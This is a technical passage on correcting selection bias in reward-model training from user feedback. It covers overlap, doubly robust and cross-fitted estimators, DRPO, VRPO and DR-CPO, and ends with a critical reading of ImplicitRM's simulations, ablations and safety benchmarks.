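Statisticians call the condition $p(X)>0$ *overlap*. Many guarantees need *strict overlap*, which means the propensity never falls below some fixed positive number. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this assumption is much stronger than it looks when the data describe each example in detail.

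Propensities can become very small because small differences accumulate. Suppose users rate half of the responses that have no discouraging features, and each discouraging feature, such as being long or being a refusal, lowers the propensity by a fifth. With 10 such features, the propensity is 0.054 and the inverse propensity weight is 19. With 20, the propensity is 0.006 and the weight is 173.

More generally, suppose users rate 1% of all responses and at least 0.1% of every kind. No kind of text can then be more than about ten times as common among unrated responses as among rated ones. The argument of D'Amour and colleagues limits the average gap between the two groups' means to about $3/\sqrt d$ standard deviations across $d$ uncorrelated features. This limit is 0.30 for 100 features and 0.05 for 4,096, a common length for the vectors that language models use to represent text. If the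 average gap is larger, some responses must have propensities below 0.1%. The limit is looser for correlated features, and a language model's features are often strongly correlated.

Detailed data about each response also help, because they make it more plausible that feedback doesn't depend on the label once those details are taken into account. D'Amour and colleagues emphasise the conflict between this benefit and overlap, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a central difficulty with overlap. A reward model that uses the full text has very detailed data about the response, but it still lacks facts about the user that may affect both whether they like the response and whether they rate it.

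One remedy is to drop examples with extreme propensities, which statisticians call *trimming*. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can discard most of the data. If users rate 1% of responses, the average propensity is 0.01, so at most 20% of responses can have a propensity of 0.05 or more. Trimming at 0.05 would therefore remove at least 80% of the log, and the loss would cover only responses that people readily rate. Clipping at 0.05 would keep all the responses but give at least 80% of them the same weight, which would undo the correction among them. A threshold of 0.05 is therefore far too high for a typical chatbot, even though it would seem cautious if users rated half of all responses.

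A flexible propensity network can fail in the opposite direction by memorising which responses users rated. It then outputs 1 for those responses and 0 for the rest, so every rated response has a weight of 1, as if the developer had never corrected for propensity.

The developer can reduce these problems by assuming that the propensity depends on only a few features, such as the response's topic and length. Strict overlap then needs to hold only for combinations of those features. But the weights correct only for differences those features capture. If users also rate rude replies more often than polite ones, a model based on topic and length will give rude replies too much weight. The developer can safely leave out features that affect whether users rate a response but are unrelated to whether they like it, as may be true of how prominently the app displays the thumbs. Including such features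 makes the weights more variable without removing any bias.

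## Do doubly robust methods solve the problem?

Subtracting a constant baseline from every observed loss makes the weighted estimate less variable, but doesn't change which reward model has the lowest loss. A *doubly robust* method instead subtracts a separate prediction for each response, using an *outcome model* that estimates a missing loss directly from the prompt and response. The resulting estimate converges to the true loss if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. If both are wrong, it can be less accurate than the outcome model alone.

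### The augmented estimator

Take thumbs ratings, where the label is visible whenever $T_i=1$. Write $\hat\ell_i(\theta)$ for the outcome model's prediction of the loss on response $i$. The augmented estimator is

$$L_{\mathrm{DR}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{T_i}{\hat p(X_i)}\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\hat\ell_i(\theta)\big)\right].$$

The first term uses the prediction for every response, rated or not. The second uses the rated responses to estimate how far off the predictions are, and adds the difference. Suppose the outcome model predicts a loss of 0.6 for every chat response, the real loss is 0.8 and the propensity is 0.1. Each rated response then adds $0.2/0.1=2$ to the correction. One response in ten has a rating, so the correction averages 0.2 and the estimate averages 0.8.

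*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) credits this formula to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who first proposed it in 1976 for surveys with known selection probabilities. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version in 1994 for regression with missing data.

To find the bias, hold the labels fixed and average over who gives feedback, so that $T_i$ becomes $p(X_i)$. Subtracting the ideal loss leaves

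$$\text{bias}=\frac1N\sum_i\left(\frac{p(X_i)}{\hat p(X_i)}-1\right)\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\hat\ell_i(\theta)\big).$$

Each term is the relative error in the propensity times the error in the predicted loss. If the propensities are correct, the first factor is zero. If the outcome model is correct, it predicts the average loss over users who would like the response and users who wouldn't, so the second factor averages to zero across users.

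The estimator can also have much lower variance. The variance formula is the same as for the weighted loss, except that $(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i)^2$ replaces $\ell_i^2$. In the earlier log of 10,000 responses with a chat propensity of 0.01, ordinary weighting had a standard deviation of 0.056. The standard deviation falls to 0.014 with an outcome model that is off by 0.2 on chat replies, where the true loss is 0.8, and by 0.05 on factual answers.

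### When both models are wrong

The product of two small errors is smaller than either, but the relative error in a propensity isn't always small. Suppose the true propensity is 0.05 and the outcome model predicts a loss 0.2 too low. Using the outcome model alone then gives a bias of −0.2.

| Estimated propensity | $p/\hat p-1$ | Bias of the augmented estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
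| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.01 | 4 | +0.8 |

If the true propensity is 0.05, an estimate of 0.10 halves the outcome model's bias, while an estimate of 0.02 replaces it with a larger bias in the opposite direction. For a single kind of response, the correction makes the bias larger whenever the estimated propensity is less than half the true one. An overestimate only weakens the correction, so at worst the outcome model's own bias remains.

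Across a whole log, positive and negative products of the two models' errors can cancel. They are less likely to cancel if both models fail on the same responses, which is a real danger with unusual kinds of text because both models have few examples to train on.

In reward modelling, an outcome model that predicts whether users like a response is itself a reward model, so a developer who knew it was correct could use it directly. The two-model approach makes more sense when the outcome model uses information that the reward model can't have, such as the user's next message.

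Training on the augmented loss also brings back an earlier problem. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the augmented loss is the same as ordinary cross-entropy with the label

$$\hat m(X_i)+\frac{T_i}{\hat p(X_i)}\big(Y_i^*-\hat m(X_i)\big),$$

where $\hat m$ is the outcome model's predicted probability of a like. For a chat reply with $\hat m=0.6$ and $\hat p=0.1$, the label is 0.6 if nobody rates it, 4.6 after a thumbs-up and −5.4 after a thumbs-down. These average out correctly, but with labels outside the range from 0 to 1, the loss again has no lower bound.

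### Kang and Schafer's simulation

Advocates of double robustness had argued that it gives an analyst two chances to get a nearly correct answer. Kang and Schafer tested what happens when both models are somewhat wrong, as they usually are in practice.

They simulated a population with a mean outcome of 210. Four independent, normally distributed variables determined both the outcome and the probability of observing it (the propensity). Half of the outcomes were missing, and the observed half had a mean of 200. A linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the propensity would both have been correct if fitted to the four variables, but the analyst saw only nonlinear transformations of them. Models fitted to the transformations were wrong but looked trustworthy. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and standard checks showed no obvious problem.

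The table gives the root-mean-square error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 units each.

| Method | Both models right | Only propensity right | Only outcome right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Self-normalised weighting alone | 1.81 | 1.81 | 12.10 | 12.10 |
| Augmented estimator | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 157.21 |
| Outcome model fitted with inverse propensity weights | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 3.33 |
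| Outcome model with propensity groups as extra inputs | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 2.10 |

The last three methods are doubly robust, and all do well when at least one model is right. When both models are wrong, none of them beats the outcome model alone. The augmented estimator's error of 157 comes partly from a few extreme samples, but its median error of 5.32 is also worse than the outcome model's 1.15. More data didn't help either, since its root-mean-square error was lower, at 12.96, with only 200 units per sample.

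Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and traced the extreme results to individual units. In one sample, the wrong propensity model gave a weight of 17,068 to a unit that should have had a weight of 38.7, and the augmented estimate of the mean was −2,213. They pointed out that Robins had previously warned about highly variable weights and said that an outcome model might be preferable when they occur.

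They also argued that the outcome model had done well by luck. Many missing outcomes belonged to units unlike any the analyst had observed, and the wrong linear model happened to extrapolate well to them. To show this, they reversed the roles, hiding the observed outcomes and revealing the missing ones. With both models wrong and 1,000 units, the outcome model's root-mean-square error was now 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for the doubly robust methods and 2.5 for plain inverse propensity weighting.

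Nobody analysing real data knows which of these situations they are in. Robins and colleagues say that when the weights vary a lot, analysts usually can't determine this from the data, and no single estimator is adequate. They suggest fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then computing an estimate for every pair. If one of the propensity models is correct, the estimates that use it should agree, up to sampling error, regardless of the outcome model. A wrong model can also pass this test when there is too little data to expose it.

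They also prefer estimators that can't produce impossible values. If a log of 1,000 responses contains one liked response with an estimated propensity below 1/17,000, plain weighting puts the share of liked responses above 1,700%. Any exactly unbiased estimator will produce impossible values in some samples. They write that when weights are highly variable, "'boundedness' trumps unbiasedness". In their version of the original simulation, one bounded doubly robust method had a root-mean-square error of 2.8 when both models were wrong, compared with 84 for the augmented estimator and 1.7 for the outcome model alone.

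### Flexible models and cross-fitting

Kang and Schafer's misspecified models were simple linear and logistic models. A neural network can fit far more functions, so it is less likely to be misspecified, but it can also memorise its training data.

Suppose a log has 5,000 chat replies with an average true loss of 0.8, and users rated 50 of them. The outcome model memorises the losses on the 50 rated replies and predicts 0.6 for the rest. Its error on every rated reply is zero, so the doubly robust correction is zero, and the estimate is about 0.60 even with perfect propensities.

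Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, solve this with *cross-fitting*:

1. Split the data at random into several parts.
2. For each part, fit the propensity and outcome models on all the other parts.
3. Use those models to compute the augmented estimate on the part they haven't seen.
4. Average the results.

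In the example, the outcome model now predicts 0.6 for the rated replies too, because it wasn't trained on them. This makes its error of 0.2 visible, and the correction brings the average estimate to 0.8. The random split can affect the result in small samples, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with different splits and reporting the median.

They prove that the error of the final estimate is then approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, as if the analyst had known both functions. The main condition is

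$$\|\hat p-p\|\times\|\hat m-m\|\le\delta_N N^{-1/2},$$

where each $\|\cdot\|$ is a root-mean-square error and $\delta_N$ tends to zero as the data grow. It is enough for both errors to shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$, which is a much slower rate than $N^{-1/2}$. A more accurate model can also compensate for a less accurate one. If the propensity is known, the outcome model only has to converge to the truth, however slowly. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, note that this flexibility allows the use of complex data such as text.

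The theorem also requires propensities to stay above some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, and small propensities make the rate condition harder to meet in practice. Because the estimator divides by $\hat p$, the bias can be as large as the product of the two models' errors divided by $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 responses, $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. If both models have an error of 0.05, the product is 0.0025, well below 0.01, but with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bias could be 0.25.

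The result covers a single number or a short list of numbers, such as the share of responses that users like or the loss of one fixed reward model. It doesn't cover a reward model that the developer chose by minimising the estimated loss.

Whether another formula can improve on the product of errors depends partly on what the analyst knows. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (2026) describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found the best possible worst-case guarantee for several standard problems when the analyst treats both models as black boxes and knows only bounds on their errors. An analyst who knows more about the functions can sometimes beat the product rate. According to *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (2026), this can happen when one function is much harder to learn than the other.

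Another option is to divide each model's error into a part due to its limited form and a part due to limited data. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) derives an error rate from these quantities and proves that no estimator can guarantee a uniformly smaller one without further information. These are worst-case results, and *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* (2026) shows that the standard estimator still isn't always the best choice. (An estimator is *inadmissible* if some other estimator does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.) But a developer whose two networks are both badly wrong still needs better information, such as propensities set by experiment.

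### Doubly robust preference optimisation

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to the policy instead of the reward model. Their method, Doubly Robust Preference Optimization (DRPO), uses comparisons in which a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ generates two responses $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(2)}$ to each prompt $x$, and an annotator picks one. Let $Z$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first and 0 otherwise, and let $g(x,y,y')$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ given $x$.

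The goal is to estimate a policy's *total preference* $V(\pi)$, the probability that an annotator prefers its response to one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference policy takes the place of the propensity, because it determines how often each response appears in the data. The preference model $\hat g$ takes the place of the outcome model. For each pair, with $x$ omitted from the ratios, the estimator computes

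$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y^{(a)})\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y^{(1)})}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(1)})}-\frac{\pi(y^{(2)})}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(2)})}\right)\big(Z-\hat g(x,y^{(1)},y^{(2)})\big),$$

and then averages over all $n$ pairs. The first part asks the preference model how new responses from $\pi$ would fare against the two logged ones. The second part corrects it using the annotator's actual choice. Suppose $\pi$ is twice as likely as the reference policy to write the first response and half as likely to write the second. If the annotator picks the first and $\hat g$ gave this a probability of 0.6, the correction is $0.5\times(2-0.5)\times0.4=0.3$.

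Assuming that $\hat g$ and $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ come from separate data or cross-fitting, Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error equals

$$\mathrm{SEB}+O\!\left(\frac{e_g}{n}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{e_\pi}{n}\right)+O\big(e_\pi^2\,e_g^2\big),$$

where $e_g=\|\hat g-g\|$ and $e_\pi=\|\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1\|$ are root-mean-square errors. SEB, the semi-parametric efficiency bound, is the lowest error that one can hope for, and is proportional to $1/n$. The next two terms are extra variance, which disappears as data accumulate. The last is the squared bias, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it unless the models improve too. It is zero if either model is exactly right.

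DRPO then searches for the policy with the highest estimated total preference, minus the usual KL penalty with strength $\beta$. Let $v$ measure the complexity of the class of policies $\Pi$ that it searches. The gap in total preference between the best policy in $\Pi$ and the one that DRPO selects is

$$O\left(\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+e_\pi\,e_g\right).$$

This is a stronger kind of result than unbiasedness for a fixed model, because it covers the policy that the optimiser actually picks.

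A similar bound on lost reward allows a comparison with standard methods, assuming the Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to preferences as InstructGPT's loss does. Let $e_r$ be the error in the learned reward. The corresponding term is $e_r$ for two-stage RLHF and $e_\pi e_r$ for DRPO. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, it is $e_\pi$. If both errors are 0.2, DRPO's term is 0.04 and the other two are 0.2. These are upper bounds, so a smaller one doesn't prove that the policy is better.

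The product is also an improvement on two-stage RLHF only if $e_\pi$ is below 1, which is hard to achieve when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is unknown. Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a response is its tokens' probabilities multiplied together. Suppose each token's estimated probability is off by about 5% in a random direction, independently of the others. Over 300 tokens, $e_\pi$ is then about 1.1. At 10% per token it is about 4.3, which would make DRPO's term more than four times as large as two-stage RLHF's. A developer who generated the responses with its own model can avoid this problem by calculating $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ exactly.

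### Coverage for long responses

Knowing the reference policy isn't enough if its responses differ too much from the new policy's. The error theorem assumes *coverage*, which here means the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi/\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ never exceed some constant. The theorem about the selected policy assumes this for every policy in $\Pi$, since the optimiser could choose any of them.

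With text, such a constant can be enormous. If a policy gives each token in a response a probability just 1.05 times the reference policy's, the ratio for a response of 300 tokens is

$$1.05^{300}\approx2.3\text{ million}.$$

Suppose most of the new policy's responses to a prompt have ratios this large. The reference policy would then generate such responses less than once in two million samples, so a realistic dataset would contain none. The guarantee would still hold, but its $O(\cdot)$ notation hides the size of the constant. This is the same overlap problem that small propensities cause, here in text, and it gets worse as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

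In practice, Xu and colleagues clip extreme ratios. As with clipped propensities, this reduces variance and introduces bias. It also weakens double robustness, because a correct reference policy can no longer make up for a wrong preference model on the responses where the policy has changed most. Under a cap of 10, for example, a response with a ratio of 2.3 million gets less than a hundred-thousandth of its proper weight in the correction.

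### How DRPO performed

Xu and colleagues first tested whether the estimator is doubly robust in practice. They fine-tuned a small language model to write IMDb-style film reviews and used it as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, favouring positive reviews. They then trained a second policy with DPO and found by extensive sampling that its true total preference was 0.681.

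The experiment compared four versions of the estimator over 500 simulations, with the preference model and the reference policy each either correct or wrong. The wrong preference model returned random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. With both wrong, the error was much larger than in the other versions and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. Making either one correct reduced the error substantially, and with both correct it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

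This confirms the theory in a case where one model is exactly right. It is weaker evidence for how doubly robust methods perform when a developer has two plausible but imperfect models, as in Kang and Schafer's simulation, where they performed poorly.

For policy training, they used two public datasets and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses was better. On TL;DR, where the task is to summarise Reddit posts, DRPO beat both DPO and standard RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its win rates against seven variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. With a more general preference model, it did better than all the other methods.

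On a separate benchmark of general instructions, DRPO performed about as well as three DPO variants designed for noisy labels and better than the other methods. The DRPO paper suggests that DRPO did well on TL;DR because the available reference policy was wrong, since it came from a filtered part of the data. That is plausible, but without measurements of $e_\pi$ and $e_g$ on these datasets, we can't tell from the win rates how much of the advantage came from double robustness.

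### Two related methods

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a similar correction to reduce variance when training on comparisons. Four of the five authors also worked on DRPO. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a large auxiliary model to predict preferences. Let $h(x,y,y')$ be the reward model's expected loss on a pair of responses if the auxiliary model's predictions are right. VRPO then minimises the average over labelled pairs of

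$$\ell_i-h\big(x_i,y_i^{(1)},y_i^{(2)}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[h(x_i,y,y')\big].$$

Suppose a labelled pair has a loss of 0.9, and the auxiliary model predicted a loss of 0.8 for that pair but predicts only 0.5 for a typical pair from the same prompt. The adjusted loss is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is lower than 0.9 because the labelled pair was predicted to be harder than usual. The developer can estimate the typical predicted loss precisely by generating many more responses, which don't need labels.

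If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is correct, the two added terms cancel on average, however bad the auxiliary model is. Ye and colleagues therefore focus on cases where the reference policy is known or well estimated, and describe double robustness as a secondary benefit. They prove that when the reward or preference model is misspecified, VRPO reduces both the policy's lost reward and the variance of the estimated parameters. When both models are correctly specified, VRPO makes no difference in large samples. In an evaluation on HH, VRPO's responses were preferred to those of nine other methods 53% to 98% of the time.

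VRPO's loss doesn't contain the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so long responses don't produce enormous weights. However, it improves the reward model's fit only to responses that the reference policy would write. When developers use VRPO in two-stage RLHF, the second stage still relies on the reward model's scores for new kinds of responses.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, work with individual texts that each have a numerical rating, which is closer to a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They note that people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. They address this by using experiments in which researchers assigned texts to readers at random. Causal preference optimisation (CPO) weights each rating by $\pi(y)/P_R(y)$, where $P_R$ is the probability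 of a text in the experiment. A doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model, which can also learn from non-randomised data.

Since the experimenters chose $P_R$, one of the two models is correct by design, so by the theorem DR-CPO is unbiased even if the outcome model is wrong. But the theorem also requires that the policy never generate a text with $P_R=0$. If an experiment draws its texts from a fixed collection, the policy cannot generate any text outside that collection. Lin and colleagues expect this assumption to matter little in practice. In their experiments, they replaced the known $P_R$ with an estimate from a fine-tuned language model because it worked better. The estimate gives new texts a positive probability, but it is not correct by design.

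In their experiments, adding an outcome model didn't always help. On comments labelled for hate speech, DR-CPO did significantly better than a method that used only an outcome model, and slightly better than CPO. On texts about protests in Hong Kong, where readers' ratings were hard to predict, CPO did better than DR-CPO. This fits their variance formula, in which an outcome model helps only if it predicts well and the developer generates enough extra texts.

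In a harsher test, they reversed the sign of every rating used to train the outcome model. The method that relied on that model alone got significantly worse, but DR-CPO improved, and they don't explain why. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. On a sample of the Hong Kong texts, it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

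### Double robustness with hidden propensities

All three methods protect mainly against errors in the reference policy or the preference model.

| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented loss for thumbs | Probability that a user rates the response | Predicted loss |
| DRPO | Reference policy | Preference model |
| VRPO | Reference policy | Auxiliary preference model |
| DR-CPO | Probability of the text in the experiment | Predicted rating |

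The methods for language models assume that every response or pair in the data has a label. In a chatbot log, a response gets a label only if the chatbot writes it and the user rates it. Suppose a chatbot writes short and long answers equally often, and users rate 5% of the short ones and 1% of the long ones. Then 83% of the rated answers are short. A developer who knows the chatbot's policy exactly would still give long answers too little weight, unless the calculation also included the propensity.

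The augmented loss for thumbs does include the propensity, but assumes that the propensity doesn't depend on the label. Kang and Schafer call this assumption the foundation of doubly robust methods and say it is often unrealistic. In the earlier example where dissatisfied users were twice as likely to leave a rating, 60% of users liked the response but only 43% of the ratings were positive. A propensity model that outputs the overall rating rate of 0.07 and an outcome model that outputs 0.43 both fit the data perfectly. The average correction is therefore zero, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.43 instead of 0.60.

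With copies, the developer can't even compute the correction, because $T$ is hidden. The product $TY^*$ is just the copy indicator $Y$, but $T\hat m$ is unknown whenever the user doesn't copy. The natural substitute is to replace $T$ in that product with its estimated average $\hat p$, but then the outcome model cancels:

$$\hat m+\frac{Y-\hat p\,\hat m}{\hat p}=\frac{Y}{\hat p}.$$

This leaves ordinary weighting, which can't distinguish users disliking chat replies from users seldom copying them. An outcome model trained on the same copies doesn't help, because converting copies into likes requires assuming a propensity, the rate at which users copy replies they like. If the developer wrongly assumes that this rate is one half for chat replies, both the weighting and the outcome model will give a liking rate of 0.08 instead of 0.80.

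## Have unbiased methods produced better models in tests?

A method can work well even if nobody can check the conditions of its proof. In tests on simulated feedback, ImplicitRM predicted likes and dislikes better than 15 alternatives by the main measure. But the simulation leaves out the problem ImplicitRM was designed to solve, and similar corrections helped little in a much larger test on real clicks in web search.

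### ImplicitRM's scores

Wang and colleagues used three public datasets in which every response has a rating. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses rated for helpfulness. UltraFeedback covers about 64,000 prompts, with responses rated by GPT-4 rather than people. PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues rated for the severity of any harm. The researchers split the ratings at the median into likes and dislikes, hid some of the likes to imitate a copy log, and trained reward models on the result. They left the test labels intact.

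The main measure is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true labels. A model that gives every response the average score gets 0, and a perfect model gets 1. One of the 15 baselines makes no correction and counts every uncopied response as disliked. Of the others, five use propensities, seven are for positive and unlabelled data, and two are for noisy labels. The table shows $R^2$ for some of the baselines.

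| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Unbiased loss for positive and unlabelled data | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| Non-negative version of that loss | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| LaGAM (positive and unlabelled data) | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
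| SelectMix (noisy labels) | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM has the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, but four baselines beat it on mean absolute error on HelpSteer, and two do on UltraFeedback. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so it is hard to know whether its 0.03 lead in $R^2$ on HelpSteer would hold in a second run.

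An unbiased loss was not always an advantage. The non-negative loss, which is biased by design, beat its unbiased original on every dataset. Plain inverse propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method did worse on both HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. (On the other two datasets, weighting came out ahead of no correction, but its reported scores are inconsistent. Its root-mean-square errors imply an $R^2$ of about 0.20 on UltraFeedback and 0.70 on PKU-SafeRLHF.)

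Weighting and double robustness did poorly because both methods need data that includes some genuine dislikes, and a copy log has none. Wang and colleagues instead ran them with every uncopied response labelled as a dislike. Suppose 80% of users like a certain kind of chat reply and 5% of those users copy it. The labels for such replies then average 0.04. A propensity weight only rescales the loss on these replies, so the reward model learns 0.04 however accurate the propensities are. An outcome model trained on the same labels learns 0.04 too. These rows of the table show the effect of applying the methods to the wrong kind of data, so they are not evidence about how the methods perform when their assumptions hold.

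### What the simulated users did

To simulate copying, Wang and colleagues first gave each response a probability of drawing an action,

$$\mathbb{P}(T=1\mid Y^*)=0.5^{\,1-Y^*},$$

which is 1 for a liked response and 0.5 for a disliked one. At this stage, simulated users therefore copy every response they like and no others, and the log reveals every label.

The next step randomly masks liked examples until only a chosen share $\alpha$ of them still show a copy, and this masking is the only source of missing information. An earlier version of the paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* (2026), describes the same procedure. As described, the procedure gives every liked response the same propensity to show a copy, so the simulation leaves out the varying copying habits that ImplicitRM was built to handle.

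Wang and colleagues say that methods for positive and unlabelled data did worse because selection bias violates their assumptions. That cannot explain ImplicitRM's lead over the non-negative loss and the unbiased loss it is based on, because both assume a constant propensity and this simulation has one.

### A high score without the right split

Using $R^2$ also exaggerates the harm of making no correction. With a constant propensity $\alpha$, an uncorrected model's scores are too low but in the right order, and dividing them by $\alpha$ would fix them. The low scores still reduce $R^2$, just as failing to tell good responses from bad ones would.

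Suppose everyone likes half of the responses, nobody likes the other half, and the reward model can tell them apart perfectly. If half of the likes are visible, the uncorrected model scores the liked responses at 0.5 and the others at 0. Its mean squared error is $0.5\times0.5^2=0.125$ and the variance of the labels is 0.25, so $R^2$ is only 0.5.

ImplicitRM could improve on that without learning the correct split between liking and copying. When its two networks start with equal outputs, they can both end at the square root of the copy rate. For the liked responses here, that is $\sqrt{0.5}=0.71$, which is still wrong but closer to 1.

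| Share of likes visible | $R^2$, no correction | $R^2$, square-root split |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Every model in this table ranks the responses perfectly, yet the gap between the columns shrinks from 0.68 to 0.01 as more likes become visible. In the real experiment on UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and no correction also shrank, from about 0.65 at a visible share of 10% to 0.10 at 90%. Wang and colleagues take ImplicitRM's lead at every share as a sign of robustness, but the same pattern would appear if ImplicitRM had only raised scores that were too low. A measure of ranking, such as how often the model scores a liked response above a disliked one, would distinguish the two explanations. The paper's three measures ($R^2$, mean absolute error and root-mean-square error) all depend on the level of the scores.

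### The ablations

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of ImplicitRM to see which ones matter. In one version, they set the probability of "liked but not copied" to zero and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one. The soft label then becomes

$$s_i=\phi_i^{PA}+\phi_i^{PP}=Y_i+0=Y_i,$$

so a copied response gets a label of 1 and an uncopied one gets 0. This is exactly the loss with no correction. The propensity network can't make a difference either, because it shares only a frozen language model with the reward model. The two versions should therefore score the same, apart from chance.

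| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| ImplicitRM without "liked but not copied" | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Yet the reported scores differ widely. This version achieves 65% of ImplicitRM's improvement over no correction on HelpSteer, 80% on UltraFeedback and 56% on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the description of the experiment is accurate, more than half of the improvement on each dataset comes from something other than the new loss. Possible causes include a different learning rate, a different stopping time and luck. The comparisons with the other baselines may have the same problem.

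In another version, the researchers froze the propensity network, and $R^2$ fell from 0.787 to 0.646 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They concluded that propensities differ between examples, but all liked responses in the simulation had the same propensity. A network frozen before training outputs more or less arbitrary propensities, so the drop shows only that learned propensities work better than arbitrary ones.

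The method evidently does not need a ready-made reward model to succeed. By default, its features come from a reward model trained on human preferences, but with features from Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model, its $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF was still 0.806, against 0.613 with no correction.

### Training policies on the learned rewards

Wang and colleagues then used five of the reward models, all trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, to train two policies. They measured how often the policies responded safely to harmful requests from three benchmarks.

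| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no correction | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SelectMix | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3-4B, no correction | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-4B, SelectMix | 0.958 | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.897 |

In one way, these results are better evidence than $R^2$. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), generated four responses to each prompt and compared their rewards. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so halving every reward would change nothing. If the uncorrected reward model's only fault had been low scores, the policy trained on it should have done as well as the one trained on ImplicitRM's. It did clearly worse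 in all six comparisons, which suggests that ImplicitRM's reward model also ranked responses better. But given the ablation, ImplicitRM's loss may not be the reason.

Wang and colleagues trained the policies for only 20 steps, on at most 5,120 prompts, to prevent overfitting. That is reasonable for getting a good policy, but it gives the policy little time to find responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether the reward model stays reliable under heavy optimisation.

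Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the responses. It was instructed to count any refusal as safe, even a curt one, and all the test prompts are harmful requests. A policy that refused everything would therefore get a perfect score. The published results don't include tests of helpfulness or needless refusals, or the policies' scores before training. The results also can't show how much of the possible gain ImplicitRM achieved, because no policy was trained with a reward model fitted to all the labels.

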